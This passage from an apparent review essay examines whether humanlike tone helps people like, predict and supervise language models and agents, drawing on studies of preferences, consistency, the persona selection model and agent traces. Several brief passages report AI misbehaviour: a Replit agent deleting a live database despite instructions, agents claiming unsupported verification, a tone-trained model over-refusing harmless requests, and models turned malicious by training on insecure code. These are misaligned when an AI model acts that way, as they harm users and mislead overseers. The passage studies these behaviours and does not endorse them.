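Cheng and colleagues used the same method to score other qualities, for instance by comparing a text's probability after phrases such as "my friend said" and after "the stranger said". HumT correlated with social closeness (0.87), status (-0.80), femininity (0.47) and warmth (0.45). An answer that sounds human by this measure thus tends to sound like someone close to the reader and of low status. Cheng and colleagues worry that such language encourages people to rely on the model too much and reinforces a stereotype of women as subordinate. These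 are correlations among GPT-2's scores, not readers' impressions. The phrase "she said" also counts towards both human likeness and femininity, which may inflate the correlation between them.

### Was it the tone they disliked?

The answers differed in more than tone. In one pair from Chatbot Arena, a user asks "how old are you?" and an early open model called Dolly replies "i am 30 years old". The user preferred the other answer, which identified its source as an AI, perhaps because Dolly's reply was false. Most of the models date from 2023 or earlier, and their quality varied widely, so some chatty answers may have lost because they came from worse models.

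Length and refusals could also account for part of the gap. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM answers that participants had rated on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, while those one standard deviation higher in refusals and reminders that the speaker was an AI scored 2.1 points lower. Longer texts tend to have lower HumT scores, and refusals tend to contain "I", as in "I'm not a medical professional, so I can't advise you". A preference for long answers that don't refuse would therefore look partly like a preference for an impersonal tone. Cheng and colleagues matched the prompts but did not adjust for length or refusals.

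A newer experiment makes the dislike of human tone look less general. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the PRISM ratings and asked 530 of the original participants to compare them with other models in 2025. Participants preferred both versions to the ordinary Llama. A grading model scored their replies as more sycophantic and more "relationship-seeking", which includes claiming shared experiences and acting as a companion. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each extra point of relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale went with a rating 1.1 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher.

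Both results can be true, because HumT covers the opening of a single answer, while Kirk and colleagues graded whole conversations, a quarter of them about emotional wellbeing. A reply can begin impersonally and flatter the user later. People may also dislike "Happy to help!" and still reward a model that agrees with them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Feedback Forensics*, 2025) found that PRISM participants favoured more polite, less casual language, which is closer to the Butler than to the Friend in the experiment with blind listeners.

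Some studies have compared human and model text directly, and they don't agree either. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators preferred the model's polite replies to people's in 66 percent of trials. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), fewer than half the participants chose the model's reply in 20 of 23 turns, and in one turn only 5 percent did.

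People can, without contradiction, prefer replies that few people would write. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model already writes exactly as people do, training it towards the replies people like best must move it away from what they typically write. This holds even if people wrote every reply in the training data.

An overall average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose people prefer the plain answer for 60 percent of factual requests but only 20 percent of requests for comfort. If nine requests in ten are factual, people prefer the plain answer 56 percent of the time overall. A designer who looks only at that figure will choose plain answers even for people seeking comfort, who usually prefer the other style.

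People also differ in how much they value length. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations valued length less in others. A pharmacist with forty records to approve might not value it at all.

### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less humanlike. Their method, DumT, uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. They selected 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less humanlike one and trained Llama-3-8B on them in about three hours. For comparison, they trained a second copy on 500 random pairs. Instructing GPT-4o to make a text less humanlike did not work well, because the results were either stilted or hardly changed.

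Cheng and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model favours the better of two answers. Guessing would score about 0.5. The full results, in an earlier version of their paper, include some large increases and decreases.

| Part of RewardBench | Original model | Trained on random pairs | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| One set of easy chat questions | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
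| Mathematical reasoning | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound risky | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

More than half of the overall gain came from training on preferred answers of any kind. Some of the gain may also come from style. In the mathematics test, 94 percent of the wrong answers contain "I" and almost none of the right ones do, so a model could score well by avoiding the pronoun. In the chat questions, the better answers tend to be friendlier, and DumT usually favoured the less friendly ones. The fall on harmless requests is more worrying, because it didn't occur in the model trained on random pairs. Selecting for a less humanlike tone may have made DumT more likely to refuse when it shouldn't.

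People then compared DumT's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the tone had changed noticeably. They preferred DumT for 40 percent of the prompts and the original for 36 percent, and the rest had no clear winner. The difference was not significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 points in the original's favour to 12 points in DumT's, so the plainer tone probably made the answers little or no less popular. One participant liked an answer for being "More human and friendly", while another complained that "What a great question!" had "bestie vibes".

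A lower HumT score doesn't make a system easier to predict. HumT scores one text at a time, so it doesn't measure whether layout and wording stay the same from one answer to the next. Two impersonal answers can still state the same dose in different words. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether DumT's answers varied less or whether people could foresee its errors.

Other researchers have since applied HumT to newer models. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) uses it to measure the tone of replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models, not readers' preferences.

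### The most human voice and the preferred voice

In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested the same speech recordings for both human-likeness and listener preference. They took 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives and had six commercial systems speak the same words, each in eight voices. Through a simulated telephone connection, 654 American listeners heard a customer's line followed by two versions of the reply. Half of the listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to.

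When listeners compared a system's voice with the actor's original recording, they judged the system more human-like in 19 percent of trials and preferred it in 36 percent. They preferred the most popular system, Cartesia's, in 49 percent of trials, about as often as they preferred the actors. A voice can therefore sound less human than a person's and be liked about as much. But listeners preferred the actors on average, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people dislike human voices.

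The rise from 19 to 36 percent could partly reflect disagreement about taste. If every listener had chosen a companion at random, the systems would have won half the time without anyone liking them better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because listeners also ranked the systems differently on the two questions. Against an average system, a typical Rime voice won 68 percent of the time on human likeness but only 49 percent on preference, while a typical Google voice won 33 percent on human likeness and 49 percent on preference. Girard and colleagues note that a bored or curt representative may sound entirely human without being someone a customer wants to talk to.

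These results are weak evidence about the drawbacks of a robotic voice, because all six systems are designed to sound natural and none resembles the formant voices that many expert screen-reader users keep. Listeners favoured faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, which a formant voice can provide. They also preferred to talk to agents with more variation in pitch, which suggests that a flat delivery would be less welcome in a conversation. The customer-service setting also limits the results, because no one was listening for errors such as a wrong booking number.

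### Popular answers that are wrong

Preference tests don't show whether people notice mistakes. One participant in the DumT study compared answers from DumT and the original model to a request for the cheapest August flight from Rome to Vienna. DumT's answer included a claim that it had searched, a departure time and a price of €69.99. The participant preferred it because it was "less wordy". Nothing in the paper suggests that the model could search for flights, so these details were presumably made up, as were the original model's. The participant's comment doesn't mention this problem.

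People do favour accuracy to some extent when they rate answers. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena with a measure that runs from -1 to 1, where zero means no relation between a trait and people's choices. Factual correctness, as judged by another model, scored 0.11, but confident statements scored 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored -0.05. A developer who followed these votes would remove expressions of doubt, although doubt expressed in the first person helped people reject wrong medical answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

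Length misleads raters in a similar way. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, participants perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of names and numbers made almost no difference. Findeis and colleagues found that experts in the MultiPref dataset also favoured longer answers, though less strongly than non-experts did.

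## Can people predict a language model, and does a humanlike character help?

A pharmacist may like a system's answers and still be unable to predict them. Her predictions depend on how much the system varies and how well she can generalize from the answers she has seen. The best argument for giving a model a humanlike character is that it may help her generalize. People spend their lives predicting other people, so they may find a model that behaves like a person easier to predict than one that behaves like nothing they have met.

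### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose after "500 mg" the model gives "once" a probability of 90 percent and "twice" 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, "twice" appears in about one record in ten. At 0.5, the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "twice" appears in about one record in 82. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

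A temperature of zero should make the output repeatable, but Rabanser and colleagues still got different results when they ran AI agents on the same task several times. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Some of the models they tested don't let users set the temperature, so part of the variation in those models may be ordinary random choice.

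Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on paraphrases of the same benchmark questions. On average, a model gave one consistent answer to 70 to 85 percent of the questions and two to four different answers to the rest. A pharmacist who types "renal function" one day and "kidney function" the next could get different doses without suspecting why. Developers also replace models with new versions, so what users have learned about the old version's errors may no longer apply.

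Overall test scores can hide this variation. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. But suppose a model's answers to 100 questions on a 1,000-question test were no better than coin flips. The flips would mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total score would be only 0.5 percentage points. This averaging doesn't help the pharmacist, because each patient receives one dose.

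Some parts of an answer vary more than others. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between runs was 0.92 for factual items, such as the publication reference, and 0.55 for explanations. The measure compares texts, so two explanations that make the same point in different words can score low. If the pharmacist's system behaved this way, its dose field would vary less between runs than its reasons for the dose.

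### Being right every time

Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) to measure how consistently models answer easy questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions had to be easy to explain, easy for a non-expert to answer, and surprising for an advanced model to get wrong. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Each question has three close variants, which change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

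The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. The best model scored 92.4 percent, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6 percent.

Repetition alone could explain much of the top models' drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four out of four answers right 88.5 percent of the time if its errors fall at random. If its errors all fell in a few families that it always failed, its consistent score would stay near 97 percent. Assuming the consistent score requires four correct answers, the top models' results look more like random errors. These models also got at least one answer right in every family, so a supervisor couldn't learn a simple rule such as "it can't count mugs".

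The pharmacist could learn a broader rule about which inputs to check. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. If her system reads both scanned and typed prescriptions, she has some reason to check the scans first. The percentages themselves don't carry over to her work, because the researchers chose questions that models were known to fail.

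*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, found a clearer pattern in the errors. It sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes, such as missing a decisive visual cue or misidentifying an object. When five or more models failed the same task, typically about 80 percent of them failed for the same cause. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, since the most common cause accounted for only 21 percent of all failures. People can therefore learn which kinds of mistakes to expect, even if they can't predict when a model will fail.

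### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

An agent's behaviour can vary at every step of a task. Rabanser and colleagues measured this separately from accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings.

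The researchers scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds or fails all five times scores 1 on that task. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more in which one they use.

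The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. A supervisor might predict that an agent will look up a booking, check the customer's identity and issue a refund, but she would have more trouble predicting whether it will check the identity before issuing the refund.

Newer models' confidence ratings matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But a supervisor deciding which tasks to check needs the ratings to be lower on the tasks a model fails than on those it completes. Newer models were generally better at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the most recent were worse. The researchers tested only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set of tasks, and other software might produce more consistent agents.

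### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a model on every question, so people infer what it can do from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing how a model had answered another question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

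For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore focused on pairs where a change was likely. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their expectations. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

Vafa and colleagues give an example of why these expectations matter. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is more capable, but someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong, while the simpler model makes no errors on the arithmetic she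 gives it.

The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569. For a user who relies on a model only when she is 99 percent sure it is right, a wrong answer in effect counts 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 scored 0.379, the lowest of the eight. Because GPT-4 was more capable, people had more reason to expect it to succeed, including on questions it would get wrong.

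The reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99 percent level, the best model scored 0.392, and the comparison used only 500 pairs of questions. The researchers also simulated decisions about when to use a model instead of observing people make them. The models are now old, but the question of whether ability makes a model's failures harder to predict applies to newer ones too.

Other research suggests why people generalise badly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable assumption about a colleague, because someone who can solve differential equations can nearly always add. People also judge an AI's mistakes by how hard the task would be for a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier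 studies in which an error on a supposedly easy task lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than an error on a hard one.

### Teaching people where a model fails

People may predict a model better if someone teaches them its weak points. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) examines why an earlier attempt to do this with GPT-3.5 did not make people more accurate. It defines two properties that make a pattern worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

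Suppose the pharmacist's system makes 50 errors in 1,000 records, and 20 of them occur among the 60 records for patients on dialysis. The pattern has a coverage of 40 percent and an error ratio of 0.5, or 20 errors to 40 correct records. She could avoid those 20 errors by working out the 60 doses herself.

Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5 in school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had five, which covered 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2 percent. This compares only two models, but it suggests that once a developer has fixed the obvious weaknesses, the remaining errors may be too scattered to teach to supervisors. A lower threshold would reveal more patterns, and a hospital would surely want to know about a kind of record that a model gets wrong one time in ten.

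Automatic methods for finding such patterns had mixed success, but people who were taught known patterns became better at anticipating when the model would fail. Their combined accuracy with the model did not similarly improve, perhaps because someone who rightly rejects an answer may not be able to work out the correct one. A pharmacist usually can, so she may gain more from such teaching than the participants did.

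### The argument from character

The case for a humanlike character relies on people's practice at predicting characters, rather than on teaching them a model's weak points. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and further training selects one fairly coherent character from the many that the model can imitate. According to this argument, if developers keep that character steady, people will find the model easier to predict than one without a character. Brenda Laurel defended humanlike interfaces on similar grounds in 1992, but the computers of her time had not learned their behaviour from people.

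Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the fullest case for the claims about training. All three work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues. In one of their examples, a story has Linda ask David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to account for what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model learns to simulate this way personas. Later training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

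Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This makes some sense if training changes a character, because a person who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways. When researchers used the same code but added a request for insecure code to the prompt, the model did not become malicious in other conversations. This also fits the character explanation, because following a request doesn't imply malice.

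Studies of models' internal workings also support the idea. When a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people, certain patterns of activity appear inside it. Researchers can produce the same traits in the Assistant by artificially strengthening some of these patterns. The persona selection model explains these results well, but much of the explanation came after the results were known, so predicting new results would be a harder test.

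*The persona selection model*, a short introduction from Anthropic, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant will draw on some existing character whether or not its developers plan for this, and that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models. They describe Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, as partly an attempt to create a better one.

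They also warn against simply removing human traits. Training an assistant to deny having emotions might teach the model that the Assistant has them and is lying. If so, a developer who wants plainer output could accidentally make the model less honest. These reasons mainly concern how to train a safe model, and they don't show that Claude's users can predict it better than they could predict a plainer system.

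### Dennett's intentional stance

The claim that people can predict characters has a basis in philosophy. Dennett's "intentional stance" is a method of predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it is rational. He contrasted it with two other methods. In the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics. In the design stance, she assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time she set. A person playing against a chess computer can use the intentional stance to predict many of its moves by looking for good ones, without knowing anything about the program.

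The physical stance is useless to the pharmacist because it would require billions of calculations. If she knows that her system copies the kidney result from the laboratory's database, she can use the design stance to predict that the result will be out of date whenever the database is. From the intentional stance, she would reason that the system aims to avoid harm and has a record of the patient's poor kidney function, so it will suggest a lower dose.

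A humanlike character might help because the intentional stance is quick and requires no technical knowledge. Dennett didn't require a system to have a mind in any deeper sense for the stance to apply. But the stance assumes rationality, so it gives no guidance about malfunctions, and the pharmacist is there to catch the cases in which the system does something it shouldn't. To predict those cases, the observer has to consider how the system works.

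### Does the character stay the same?

The character also has to be stable enough to predict. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving like a helpful, professional assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved models away from this direction, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant. A user who has learned the character from short, practical requests may therefore predict it less well late in a long, personal conversation. The pharmacist's separate records probably carry less of this risk than one conversation that lasts all day.

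Contradictions can also appear within a single answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user the sum was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the character's habit of answering "no" to simple sums that look like trick questions conflicted with its tendency to be helpful and knowledgeable. They may be right, but few users would have predicted this answer by thinking about what a helpful, knowledgeable person would say.

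People may also need to predict more than the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model only simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant like an actor, so it could one day drop the role. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users talking. Someone who understood each character could still fail to predict the switch. The researchers are unsure how complete their account is, though they say it remained useful through 2025, when companies greatly expanded the later stages of training.

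### People expect models to choose as they would

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tests whether skill at predicting people transfers to models. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, how long to wait for a larger payment, and how to share money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and received a bonus if they came close to its average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that the model would make the same choices they had.

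The researchers describe both errors with a simple formula. Suppose people would put an average of $50 out of $100 into a risky investment, one participant would put in $70, and the model would put in $30. Her prediction of the model's investment starts somewhere between her own choice and the average, say at $60. She should then subtract $20, because the model invests that much less than the average person, but she subtracts only part of that, say $5. She predicts $55, nearly twice the model's actual $30.

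Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. In a second version of the experiment, people predicted other people's choices. They projected their own preferences about as much as before, but their predictions were far more accurate because most people make roughly similar choices. Predicting by projection depends on this similarity, and GPT-4o's choices did not resemble people's.

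He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may come closer to what people expect of them, so the argument from character could still hold. If a developer trained a model to choose as most people would, the same habits of prediction would work better. But the model still couldn't match everyone's expectations, because a cautious user and a bold one would each expect it to share their own taste.

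### Predicting values and predicting mistakes

Character seems to predict what a model will try to do better than whether it will succeed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how consistently models and human survey respondents answer questions about values when the wording changes. People gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. Yet on a separate personality test, Scout contradicted itself on about 21 percent of items with opposite meanings. A model's questionnaire answers may also differ from what it does as an agent.

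Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks come closer to testing conduct. They checked whether agents verified customers' identities, refused unauthorised changes, resisted attempts to get around company policy, and charged or refunded the right amount. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Someone who expected the agent to behave like a conscientious clerk would have been right more often about whether it followed the other rules than about whether it got the amounts right.

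Predicting a model's behavior from its values can also fail, and the consequences can be worse. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A user who assumed that a helpful assistant would never do that would have left the agent unsupervised when it needed supervision.

Marks and colleagues accept that models make mistakes unlike people's, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They compare such errors to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may not know the right temperature, in which case readers can learn nothing about the character from the error. Similarly, a model may be simulating a careful assistant without the ability to be careful.

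This defends the theory, but it means that the character doesn't help supervisors predict unintended errors, which is the main thing they need. The pharmacist may be able to predict from the character that the system won't knowingly recommend a dangerous dose. To predict that it will misread a 1 as a 7 on a scanned form, she has to know how accurately it reads scans, which she can't learn from its character. A direct test would have people predict the behavior of the same model with a steady humanlike character and with a plain manner. It would separately score their predictions of whether the model will refuse, ask or go ahead, and of whether its answer will be right. If the argument from character is sound, people should predict the humanlike version better, at least on the first score.

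### A steady character doesn't need a chatty tone

The kind of character that helps with prediction is a set of stable habits. The pharmacist's system might always leave the kidney field empty when it has no result, always flag a dose above the usual maximum, and never change a correct dose because a doctor objects. Once she knows these habits, she can predict what it will do in cases she hasn't seen. The system could show all of them through the six-field record, without conversational phrases like "Oh, hey!"

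A chatty system, though, can lack such habits. It might greet her warmly every time, yet guess a missing result one day and ask for it the next. The blind listeners preferred the formal Butler to the joking Friend, so people don't always want a character to be chatty.

Developers may still find tone and character hard to separate in training. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm also agreed more often with users who were wrong. The persona selection model could explain this, because a model that learns to write like a comforting friend may also learn a friend's reluctance to contradict. Plainness can have side effects too. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained to sound less human did worse at answering harmless requests that looked risky. A developer who changes the warmth or plainness of a model's replies therefore needs to test again whether it still asks, refuses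 and admits doubt in the same cases.

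## What helps a person find an AI agent's mistakes?

People can't reliably predict when a language model will fail, so someone who hands a task to an AI agent has to check its work. Most agents record their plans, actions and reasons in a trace for this purpose. In recent experiments, people missed many errors when using the usual traces. Better-organized traces saved time, but it is less clear whether they helped people catch more mistakes.

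### What the reviewer sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, produces a typical trace. The trace starts with the task and a plan, which the user can edit before the agent begins. Under each step of the plan, it lists and summarizes the agent's actions, such as clicks or searches. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots. The trace ends with a final answer.

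Most of a trace doesn't help a reviewer check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 traces of web agents by hand. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about three contained anything a reviewer needed, such as a search filter or a price. The others were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends.

Some parts of an agent's trace can be very useful for finding its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs. In 72 percent of them, the trace contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who found the right passage might have caught the mistake.

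Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a readable account of an agent's reasoning may not match what the model did. An agent can also overstate how much it has checked. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right essay title but claimed, without support, to have verified every condition in the question.

### Pizza, recipes and aquarium passes

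*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent.

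| Task | Wrong results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart contained two |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one |

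The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

On a similar question about a children's museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have used whichever price was easier to reach. A supervisor who knew this habit could have predicted both assumptions, but could not have learned the habit from either trace alone.

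Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowchart, citation or specification

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short explanation of the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. It included little about the process. If someone wants the price of a Friday train, for example, one requirement is that the search covers Friday. An agent estimating the cost of a family's museum membership might assume that the family won't bring guests.

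Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. They could always open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the questions were. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

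A sensible process can still contain an error in a single step. Suppose the pharmacist has an agent that searches a patient's records, finds a kidney result, looks up the dosing rule and fills in her six-field record. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether the kidney result was from yesterday or from last January. A specification could include the agent's assumption that the January result still applied, so she would know what to check.

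Some participants found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. The extra checking took time, but it may partly explain why they found more errors.

### Faster and more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

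The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new design. Dividing the gap of 1.2 by a standard deviation of about 1.3 gives roughly 0.9, and the correction lowers this to 0.85.

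When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new design instead of 271 (g = -0.65, negative because the time fell). The reduction was smaller across all answers (g = -0.29). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18).

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The small rise of two correct judgements with the new design came only from participants rejecting fewer right answers. But the new design made them more confident about the mistakes they missed.

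These effects are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved on errors runs from -1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

The green ticks may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A checklist might therefore encourage complacency, much as the steady automation did in the gauge experiments.

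### Live pages, diagrams and explanations

Zhang and colleagues built a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them for the reviewer as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the reviewer can change the location and see the right results. Fourteen people took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer this way, compared with 168 seconds using source links. They got 82 percent of the answers right, compared with 75 percent using links, but that difference was not statistically significant. The system also missed about 14 percent of the relevant pages, which a reviewer might not think to look for.

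Diagrams have worked better for mathematics than the flowchart did for web browsing. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students the same solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Students judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly with ordinary prose, 80.6 percent with highlighted steps, 82.5 percent with pseudo-code and 85.6 percent with a diagram.

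Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, higher than any of the groups. A better measure is how often students could point to the faulty step, which was 66 percent of the time with prose and 85 percent with the diagram. The diagram probably helped because it included every number and operation, so students could redo the calculation. But a box in a web agent's flowchart may show only that the agent read some reviews, and the reviewer still has to open the screenshots to check that it read them correctly.

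Adding explanations has been less successful. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when a program runs. The programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

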